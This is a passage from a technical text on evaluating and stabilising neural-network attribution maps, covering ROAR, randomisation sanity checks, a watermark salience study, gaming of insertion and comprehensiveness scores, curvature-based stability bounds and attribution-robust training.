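
Hooker and colleagues instead proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), a test that computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks on the altered images. The altered test images therefore resemble the data the new networks were trained on. The more accuracy falls, the better the map. The test takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections and trained five networks for each setting.

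Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, at every level and on all three datasets. (Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass.) The three methods did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model. SmoothGrad was also worse than random, but two variants did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

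The basic methods may fail partly because of how the test treats signs. Ranking pixels by signed score puts strong evidence against a class last, much as Grad-CAM's ReLU discards it. Squaring the scores in a single map changes the ranking only by moving pixels with large negative scores towards the top, and this alone lifted all three basic methods slightly above random.

ROAR also favours smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can often fill in scattered gaps but cannot recover a solid block. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing alone raised a map's ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test that estimates removed pixels from their neighbours.

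A deeper problem is that ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the map. Suppose an X-ray classifier relied only on the hospital's metal tag, and a faithful map highlighted it. ROAR would erase the tag and train a new network, which could identify the hospital from any of dozens of other regions. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the faithful map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of a feature is gone, so they test several levels of removal. Testing several levels would help with a few copies, but not with dozens of regions that the map correctly does not highlight.

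### Randomising the model or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps of the same image before and after changing the model. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that hardly changes in either test cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

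Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from the two methods that failed stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the bird in the picture was still recognisable and the absolute values of the scores remained similar. But the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both results arise because these methods multiply by the input, so the outline comes from the image, while much of the sign comes from the model and is lost when a heatmap displays only absolute values.

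For a few years, many researchers treated failing this test as grounds for discarding a method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and two similar maps could both be right. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which the two networks should differ, and guided backpropagation passed the test on them. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation produced different maps for these two networks and a random one, and its example maps highlighted the correct object.

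Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. First, pure noise does very well, because two unrelated noise maps are as dissimilar as the test could require, and this gives noisy methods such as the plain gradient an advantage. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. When they instead tested methods by covering regions of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation ranking.

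These critics still accept that a map that doesn't depend on the model cannot explain it. Such a map would also be useless in an explanation loss, since changing the parameters would hardly change the loss. But passing the test shows little, and failing it on one set of images doesn't rule a method out. A method's score on the test is a poor guide to how faithful its maps are.

### Tasks with a known answer

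Yona and Greenfeld's shapes are an example of planted ground truth. The researcher builds the data so that only one object predicts the label, trains a network to high accuracy, and checks whether the map highlights that object. This avoids damaging images and retraining on them. However, it requires knowing what the network uses, which can't always be inferred from how the data were made.

Hooker and colleagues' own check of ROAR is a good illustration. They generated data with 16 features according to

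$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features carry information about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until the informative features began to disappear. They concluded that only ROAR had recognised the bad ranking.

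But all 16 features also contain the shared noise $\eta$. The best linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. In a simpler case where $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which relies on $x_2$ even though $x_2$ alone reveals nothing about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore reflected what the fitted model relied on, while ROAR measured how much information about the label remained in the data. In this experiment, the deletion test was more relevant for a developer who wants to know what a particular model relies on.

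### The salience study

In a well-known case, a heatmap for a classifier of horse pictures highlighted a photographer's watermark, and researchers concluded that the classifier had learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Feature salience* (February 2026). They trained 25 networks on each of three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures, using five splits of the data and five random starting points. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless as a clue. The third version had no watermarks.

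The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.923 on confounded pictures and 0.790 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced data scored 0.886 on balanced pictures and 0.887 on confounded ones, so the watermark made almost no difference to their AUC.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark and computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages similar scores over random baselines), two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. Four rival explanations predict different patterns:

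| What drives the attribution | Prediction for the watermark's area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the label | Much higher scores after confounded training | Only slightly higher than after balanced training |
| Suppression, as the network subtracts the watermark | Higher scores after balanced training than after training without watermarks | Lower |
| Novelty | High scores only if training contained no watermarks | Highest there, but high in all three |
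| Salience, such as brightness and sharp edges | High scores whenever the watermark is visible | Yes |

The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, regardless of the training data. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2–3%. A developer could hardly have used these maps to tell a network that relied on the watermark from one that had learned to ignore it.

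To separate brightness from edges, the researchers reversed the colour code so that large numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP. It also lowered the ratio for integrated gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks. It still raised the ratio for deconvolution and the other version of LRP. In a second experiment, on pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers made whole images lighter or darker. For every method except deconvolution, the lightness channel's share of attribution rose and fell with the lightness of the test image, even when lightness had given no information about the label.

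The study is strong evidence against treating a bright watermark as a sign of a learned shortcut, but it does not extend to all attributions. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply gradients by the distance from a baseline, and the version of LRP that followed brightness does nearly the same in ReLU networks. With a black baseline, bright pixels then get high scores almost automatically. The study did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which do not multiply by this distance at the pixel level. It also used absolute values, which discard the signs, where Adebayo and colleagues had found much of the dependence on the model. All the networks shared one standard convolutional design, and the attribution methods ran with default settings.

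Some of the attribution may also have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.898 on clean pictures but 0.871 when half had watermarks, so the watermark did affect their output. The balanced networks may have used the watermark's pixels to subtract it. Comparing confounded with balanced training avoids the first problem, because both sets of networks had trained on watermarks, and the maps differed least in that comparison. Clark and colleagues warn that in tests with planted ground truth, a method that responds only to salience will appear to find the right answer if the planted object is bright or has sharp edges.

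### When the score becomes the target

If insertion measured faithfulness, the map with the highest insertion score would be an excellent explanation. Zhang and McMillan searched for such maps directly. For each image, their method looks for a mask $\alpha$, with one value between 0 and 1 per pixel, that minimises

$$-f_c\big(\alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot r\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - A\Big|.$$

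The first term raises the logit of the predicted class $c$ when the mask keeps part of the image $x$ and a plain reference image $r$ replaces the rest. The second keeps the mask's area close to a target $A$. The method leaves the classifier unchanged, finds five nested masks that keep from 10% to 90% of the image, and averages them into one map.

These maps got the highest insertion scores of any method, but they were fragmented and hard to interpret. Zhang and McMillan then ran the same kind of optimisation on an all-black image, targeting a class they chose. It made convolutional networks predict that class in 92.8–100% of cases, depending on the network, and a vision transformer in 99.5%. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimisation must have created the patterns that the networks responded to. Patterns created this way can also produce a high insertion score.

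For each original image, they also switched off the channels in a late layer of the convolutional network that contributed most to the prediction, until the predicted probability had fallen by half, and then repeated the insertion test. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score left without those channels |
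|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| Optimised, with activations constrained | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

The optimised maps kept most of their score without the channels behind the original prediction, so they were producing the same answer through other channels. Their deletion scores were the worst in the comparison, which suggests that reporting both curves is an easy safeguard. The last row uses a fix that blocks any optimisation step that would move the network's internal activations further from their values on the original image. With this fix, a black image produced the target class in about 0.1% of cases.

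The internal test switches off channels, which can put a network in a state that no image would produce. On the transformer, a similar test that masked image patches did not separate the optimised maps from some ordinary ones. Zhang and McMillan also note that more realistic fill-in values might limit the exploit.

Optimising these curves can also produce maps that do well on other tests. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to rank the pixels of any image while the classifier stays fixed. At each training step they draw a random number $k$, keep roughly the top $k$ pixels, and reward the ranking if the classifier's output stays close to the original. Averaged over many values of $k$, this reward is the area under the insertion curve. They report that the maps also change little when the input changes slightly, do well on a measure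 of how few pixels must be removed before the prediction changes, and pass the parameter randomisation test. One network that ranks the pixels of every image is probably less able to exploit the quirks of a single image than a separate search for each one, though none of these checks would detect a change in how the classifier computes its output.

Their proof also identifies an assumption behind the curves. A single ranking can be best at every step only if the best $n$ features are always among the best $n + 1$. This fails if feature A is the most useful on its own but B and C together are more useful than any pair that includes A. The map with the best total area will then not keep the best set of features at some steps.

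Scores can also rise because the model changes while the explanation stays the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, studied two common measures for text that amount to one step of deletion and one of insertion. If $e$ is the set of highlighted words and $\hat y$ is the predicted label,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat y}(e) - f_{\hat y}(x),$$

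where $f_{\hat y}$ is the model's confidence in that label. Higher is better for both, and they cannot add up to more than 1.

Texts with missing words are easy to recognise, so Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell whether an input was an ordinary text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. They left ordinary texts to the original model, but set the confidence to 1 for highlighted words alone and to 0 for the remaining words. On film reviews, this change raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights. For words highlighted at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best actual explanation method achieved without the change. The detector recognised 99% of ordinary texts, so the predictions and explanations were nearly always the same as before.

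Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a measure meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, such as by highlighting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator, trained on texts with random words missing, to predict the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data, without any further use of the model. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted words, and with more it matched the model's own accuracy of 92.5%.

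The detector trick works only if altered inputs look different from real ones, the same problem that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain the model. Retraining would defeat the trick, but Hsia and colleagues do not consider it a solution, because the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.

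## Stability under small input changes, and training for it

Faithfulness tests usually remove or replace large parts of an input. Stability tests change the input so little that the prediction stays the same, then compare the attributions before and after. The attributions often change a lot, because a network's gradient can vary substantially within a small region where its output is nearly constant.

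### A steady output with an unsteady gradient

Take a model with one feature:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, so a graph of $f$ looks like a straight line. The derivative is

$$f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x),$$

which ranges from $-9$ to 11. Between $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/1000$, the output rises by only 0.003 while the slope falls from 11 to $-9$. Differentiation multiplies the height of the wave, 0.01, by its frequency, 1,000, so even an invisible ripple has steep sides if it repeats often enough.

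With two features, the output can stay exactly the same between nearby points while the gradient changes sharply. The model $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$ returns 0 at both $(0, 0)$ and $(0, \pi/1000)$, but its gradient is $(1, 10)$ at the first point and $(1, -10)$ at the second. A gradient map would show $x_2$ as strong evidence for the class at the first point and against it at the second.

Integrated gradients (IG) is much steadier in the one-feature model. With a baseline of 0, completeness makes the score equal to $f(x) - f(0)$, which is always within 0.01 of $x$. With several features, completeness determines only the total of the scores, so their division among features can still change.

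### Curvature

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) uses curvature, which describes how fast the gradient changes, to bound how far a gradient map can move. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient without changing the output.

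The bound applies to networks that use softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, a smooth version of ReLU that becomes sharper as $\beta$ grows. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$, scaled to length one. For two nearby points on the surface, and provided the gradient between them does not come too close to zero,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0).$$

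Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature at the sharpest bend in the neighbourhood, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface. That path can be much longer than the straight line. In the two-feature model, the surface is a wavy curve, and the two points are 0.003 apart in a straight line but about 0.02 apart along the curve. Two images that look identical can therefore be far enough apart along the surface to have very different maps.

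Softplus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ goes to infinity, and this bound goes to infinity too. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at each kink, so inputs near a kink are especially likely to have unstable maps. The Hessian is zero away from the kinks, so measuring it at a single input would suggest that the network has no curvature.

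### How much the maps change

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* contains the first well-known experiments on this problem. Each map was compared with the original by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed the same. On 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels left fewer than 30% of those top pixels the same on average, for gradients, IG and DeepLIFT alike. Changes chosen to alter the map had a far larger effect, although the predicted label stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed. IG was the hardest of the three to disturb.

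Influence scores were unstable too. In a classifier of roses and sunflowers, random changes to the query lowered the rank correlation between old and new scores to about 0.8. Deliberately chosen changes left the old and new scores essentially uncorrelated, and on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues then showed that a barely visible change to an image could make its explanation map resemble a chosen target, such as the map of a different photograph. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried and left the network's outputs approximately unchanged. A doctor who relied on such a map could be looking at a pattern someone else had chosen.

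### Smoothing the explanation

One remedy, used by SmoothGrad, is to average the network's gradient over noisy copies of the input. In the one-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 would bring the average slope over unlimited copies to between 0.89 and 1.11, close to the slope of 1 that the graph appears to have. With 50 copies, the random error would still be about 1. The method does not reduce the network's accuracy, because the network does not change, but 50 copies take 50 backward passes.

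Dombrowski and colleagues reduced the computation by replacing the ReLUs with softplus only while computing the map, which takes a single forward and backward pass. They proved that, for a one-layer network, this gives the same result as averaging the gradient over a particular kind of noise. In deeper networks, the two methods produced similar-looking but not identical maps, which were about equally resistant to deliberate changes.

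Both methods explain a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. An average of gradients is the gradient of the averaged output, so SmoothGrad describes a smoothed version of the network. This is useful if the fluctuations in the output that it removes are too small to matter, but it also hides them from anyone checking whether the network has them.

### Training a smoother network

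The alternative is to reduce the curvature of the network itself. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) started from a simpler bound, in which the gradient changes by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length of the path between two inputs. In the sine example, the second derivative never exceeds 10,000, so over a distance of $\pi/1000$ the slope can change by at most about 31, compared with an actual change of 20.

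They tried three ways to lower the Hessian norm:

- Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each training step, which lowers an upper bound on the Hessian.
- Softplus replaces ReLU during training as well as for the explanation. Its second derivative is never more than $\beta/4$.
- A curvature penalty adds $\zeta \lVert H \rVert_F^2$ to the loss, where $H$ is the Hessian with respect to the input, $\lVert H \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries and $\zeta$ sets the weight.

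Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image. The researchers instead drew a random vector $v$ and computed $Hv$, whose squared length equals $\lVert H \rVert_F^2$ on average. This takes two backward passes, plus a third to update the weights. The penalty requires softplus activations because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, which leaves training nothing to reduce.

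Moderate weight decay and softplus settings kept accuracy about the same, and some weight decay improved it. Very strong weight decay lowered accuracy drastically, a $\beta$ below 5 lowered it slightly, and a large $\zeta$ also lowered it. The table gives the correlation between maps before and after adding noise of 2.5% of the pixel range to CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column is for a network trained with all three measures.

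| Attribution method | Ordinary network | All three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, object that a Hessian penalty can fall for the wrong reason. Halving a model's output halves both its gradient and its Hessian, but the relative scores of the pixels stay exactly as unstable as before. They therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient, and call the result normalised curvature. (The correlations in the table ignore scale, so shrinking gradients cannot explain the improvement there.)

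Penalising normalised curvature directly would require at least three passes through the network's whole computation. Srinivas and colleagues instead limit how much each layer can contribute to it. Their activation is a softplus shifted to pass through zero, which becomes a straight line as its parameter $\beta$ approaches 0 and a ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They train each activation's $\beta$ with a penalty on large values, apply a similar penalty to the layers that rescale activations, and fix the scale of the linear layers. The penalties depend only on the parameters, so they limit curvature everywhere, not just at the training images. The resulting networks had more stable gradients and similar accuracy, and training them took a fraction of the computation of adversarial training.

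### Robust attribution regularisation

Adversarial training changes each training input slightly in whatever way most increases the loss, and then trains the network to classify the altered input correctly. (Han and Tsvetkov compared their influence loss with a different method of the same name.) Its purpose is to protect predictions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, extended the idea to attributions:

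$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \big\lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\big\rVert_1\Big].$$

The set $N(x,\varepsilon)$ contains all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')$ assigns each pixel a share of the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$, with the original image $x$ as the baseline. The norm adds up the absolute values of these shares. For each image, training searches for the change within $\varepsilon$ that makes this sum largest, then adjusts the network to reduce it.

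Ordinary adversarial training is a special case. If the formula used the plain sum of the scores with $\lambda = 1$, completeness would make that sum $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, and the objective would reduce to the worst loss in the neighbourhood. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the plain sum is 0 but the sum of absolute values is 6. Adversarial training can therefore leave large changes in attribution unpenalized if they cancel. Approximating IG with a single gradient at $x$ gives another special case, the penalty on input gradients that Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992.

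Chen and colleagues also tried a version that adds the attribution term to the worst-case loss instead of the ordinary loss. In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) compared this version with their own method. Their method concentrates the map for the correct class on a few pixels, spreads out the map for the most likely wrong class, and penalises changes more heavily on pixels that initially had high scores.

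Both groups tested IG maps on images altered to change the map but keep the prediction. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy on unaltered images. The second is the share of the map's top 100 pixels (1,000 for flowers) that stayed in the top 100 (or 1,000) after the alteration.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Chen and colleagues | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
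| Handwritten digits | 99.2% / 46.6% | 98.4% / 62.6% | 98.3% / 72.5% | 98.4% / 81.0% |
| Clothing | 90.9% / 39.0% | 85.7% / 46.1% | 85.4% / 72.1% | 85.5% / 81.5% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% / 54.2% | 97.6% / 68.9% | 95.7% / 74.0% | 97.6% / 77.2% |
| Flowers | 86.8% / 8.1% | 83.8% / 55.9% | 82.4% / 66.3% | 83.1% / 69.5% |

Training on attributions made the maps more stable than adversarial training did, but lowered accuracy by about one to five points compared with ordinary training. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation over all pixels was only 0.18 after ordinary training and 0.35 with the best method, even though 81% of the top pixels stayed the same.

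The computation is heavy because every step of the search for $x'$ differentiates IG, which is already a sum of gradients, and updating the weights differentiates it again. Sarkar and colleagues' extra terms add up to 20–25% more training time. Chen and colleagues found the objective hard to minimise. When training on digits stopped, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training also became more unstable in deeper networks. They suspect that the second derivatives cause these problems.

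### Adversarial training without an explanation loss

*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether the extra term is worthwhile. It compares three standard forms of adversarial training, which do not use explanations, with six methods designed to protect explanations, including an adaptation of Chen and colleagues' loss. The tests used Grad-CAM maps from a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs.

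One test altered images to keep the prediction but move the map towards a chosen target. Against the three standard methods, no altered image produced a map close enough to the target to meet a success threshold based on human judgements. Five of the six specialised methods were ineffective. The standard methods also took 91 to 96 seconds per pass through the training data, while most of the specialised ones took roughly ten minutes.

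All the defences reduced accuracy on unaltered images, by 5 to 22 percentage points. The original networks classified at least 91.6% of these images correctly, compared with 74.6% to 79.8% for the three standard methods. Adversarial training also takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the seven search steps used here needs a forward and backward pass.

These results seem to conflict with the table above, where training on attributions gave more stable maps. The studies used different attribution methods, and Hahnemann and colleagues could not find good training settings for most of the specialised methods in the tests that preserved the prediction. They also fine-tuned their own specialised versions for fewer passes than the standard ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from how hard these losses are to minimise, which Chen and colleagues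 also noticed. Hahnemann and colleagues consider it an open question why the standard methods succeeded.

### Adding smoothing to adversarial training

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured several properties of saliency maps separately. They trained networks on three image datasets using ordinary training, adversarial training, or adversarial training with an added block that blurs an early layer's feature maps. The block adds the blurred feature maps back to the originals, so later layers still receive the fine detail.

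Their theoretical argument for smoothing is limited. It bounds the change in the gradient of a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, by the curvature of $H$ and the size of the weights. The gradient of this model is always a multiple of $w$, so with an increasing $H$, a change in the input can make the map brighter or dimmer but cannot change the ranking of the pixels, which changes greatly in deep networks.

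The experiments are more informative. The table gives results for gradient maps. The three numbers in each cell are for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Sparsity (higher means fewer pixels hold most of the attribution) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
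| Change in map relative to change in output (lower is more stable) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, when Bhusal and colleagues compared the maps directly, more stable under noise. Smoothing improved this stability further. The third row shows stability relative to the model's output, where adversarial training did worse than ordinary training. Smoothing recovered some of the loss but never matched ordinary training, and the same was true for IG maps in this comparison. However, adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, and if the output changes less, this ratio can get worse even when the map also changes less.

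The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with ROAD, where a higher score is better. For gradient maps, adversarial training alone changed the score by at most 0.03. Adding smoothing raised it from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the other two datasets. For IG maps, training with smoothing scored lower than ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST (0.28 against 0.32) but higher on the other two. ROAD also tends to favour blurry maps, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reported, so a higher score from a method that blurs feature maps is weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

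Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. The maps were from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the two more trusted kinds of network were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones, so the cleaner maps led students to put more trust in worse classifiers.

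### Stable but unfaithful maps

Stability training could even produce a map that is the same for every image and so contains no information about the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that a loss that only compares the maps of an image and its altered copy can reach its minimum this way. Their losses therefore also penalise departures from the maps the network produced before stability training. This rules out a constant map but also preserves any errors in the original maps.

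A gradient can be stable and misleading even if the model was never trained against it. For example, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ saturates at $x = 1$. Above that point its gradient is always 0, which is stable but misses the model's reliance on $x$. Reducing curvature cannot fix this because the function has no curvature there.

Comparisons between attribution methods have the same problem. Guided backpropagation was among the most stable methods in Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues' experiment, but it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. A map that mostly follows the edges in an image will be stable under faint noise because the noise barely changes the edges.

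Stability also doesn't show that a model relies on the right evidence. Chen and colleagues think their training could plausibly help remove shortcuts, but they leave this for future work and note that a stable attribution may be incorrect. A shortcut can be very stable too. For example, the metal token on a chest X-ray stays bright under faint noise, so a classifier could rely on it for every copy of the film and give the same faithful map each time.

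### When an unstable map is correct

An attribution should change if the model's reliance changes. Suppose a classifier outputs $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the stronger of two signs of disease. At $(1.01, 1)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and at $(1, 1.01)$ it is $(0, 1)$. The output is 1.01 at both points, but a small increase in $x_1$ raises it only at the first and a small increase in $x_2$ only at the second. An attribution that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of the points. Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs have similar reasons fails for this model.

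*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* makes this distinction about its own results. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change at one input, so it can be correct at both the original and the altered image even when the two maps differ greatly. The difference then comes from the network, not from an error in the explanation method.

How useful such a map is depends on the size of the input change the user cares about. In the sine example, the slope at $x = 0$ is 11. Increasing $x$ by 0.0001 raises the output by 0.0011, so the gradient is accurate for very small changes. Increasing $x$ by 0.1 raises the output by only 0.095, an average slope of just under 1. For changes of that size, the gradient is misleading and a smoothed gradient is better.

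To check which case applies, one can change a feature by a realistic amount and rerun the model, both on the original input and on slightly altered copies. If the measured effect stays the same while the gradient varies, the instability comes from fluctuations in the model's output that are too small to matter. If the measured effect also varies, the model's reliance on the feature is unstable, and smoothing the attribution map would hide a real problem.

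The ripples matter more when the explanation loss includes a gradient. In the sine example, the slope is zero wherever $\cos(1000x) = -0.1$, about every 0.003 on average. If the training inputs fell on such points, a gradient penalty would be zero even though the output still rose steadily with $x$. Penalising the gradient over a neighbourhood of each input makes it harder to get a zero penalty this way.

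### Maps from retrained models

Sarkar and colleagues also compared maps of the same images from networks trained for stability and an ordinary network trained for the same task. For flowers, the rank correlation with the ordinary network's maps was 0.72 with adversarial training, 0.80 with Chen and colleagues' method and 0.90 with Sarkar and colleagues' method. For handwritten digits, all three correlations were above 0.98, partly because most of each digit image is black and IG with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero in every network.

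They treat closeness to the ordinary network's maps as a sign of quality. That would be reasonable if the ordinary maps were faithful and both networks relied on the same features. But training for stability may change which features a network relies on, and a faithful map should then change too. The training objective also changed in both this comparison and Hahnemann and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, so neither isolates the effect of retraining from a different random start.

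Even two networks trained with the same objective could produce different maps of the same X-ray that are both faithful. *The Attribution Impossibility* points out that equally accurate networks can depend on different features. Erasing the hospital's token from the X-ray and running both networks again would show whether only one of them relied on it.

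## Why the data leave a model's explanation undetermined

Two networks can give the same output for every image in the training and test sets and still have different gradients at those images. A gradient also describes how the output responds to input changes that never occur in the data. The data therefore determine only part of the gradient, and training on an explanation loss can alter the rest.

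### Two features that always move together

Suppose a dataset has two features and $x_2 = 2x_1$ in every example, perhaps because both record the same length but the second uses units half the size. On these data, a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ outputs $(w_1 + 2w_2)x_1$. The weight pairs $(3, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-5, 4)$ therefore all give the same output, $3x_1$. Their gradients differ, however, because the gradient of a linear model is its weights.

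| Weights (gradient) | Gradient times input at (1, 2) | Output at (1, 2) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| (−5, 4) | (−5, 8) | 3 | −5 |

The training loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so it is the same for all three pairs. More data does not help if the new examples follow the same rule. Completeness does not help either, because the scores in the second column sum to 3 in every row. (Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores.) The models differ only on inputs that break the rule, such as $(1, 0)$.

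Gradient descent arrives at one pair of weights, which depends on the starting weights. For each example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of $(x_1, x_2)$, and so of $(1, 2)$. Training therefore moves the weights only along that direction, never along the perpendicular direction, $(2, -1)$. If the correct output is $3x_1$, training from $(0, 0)$ ends at $(0.6, 1.2)$, while training from $(2.4, -1.2)$ ends at $(3, 0)$.

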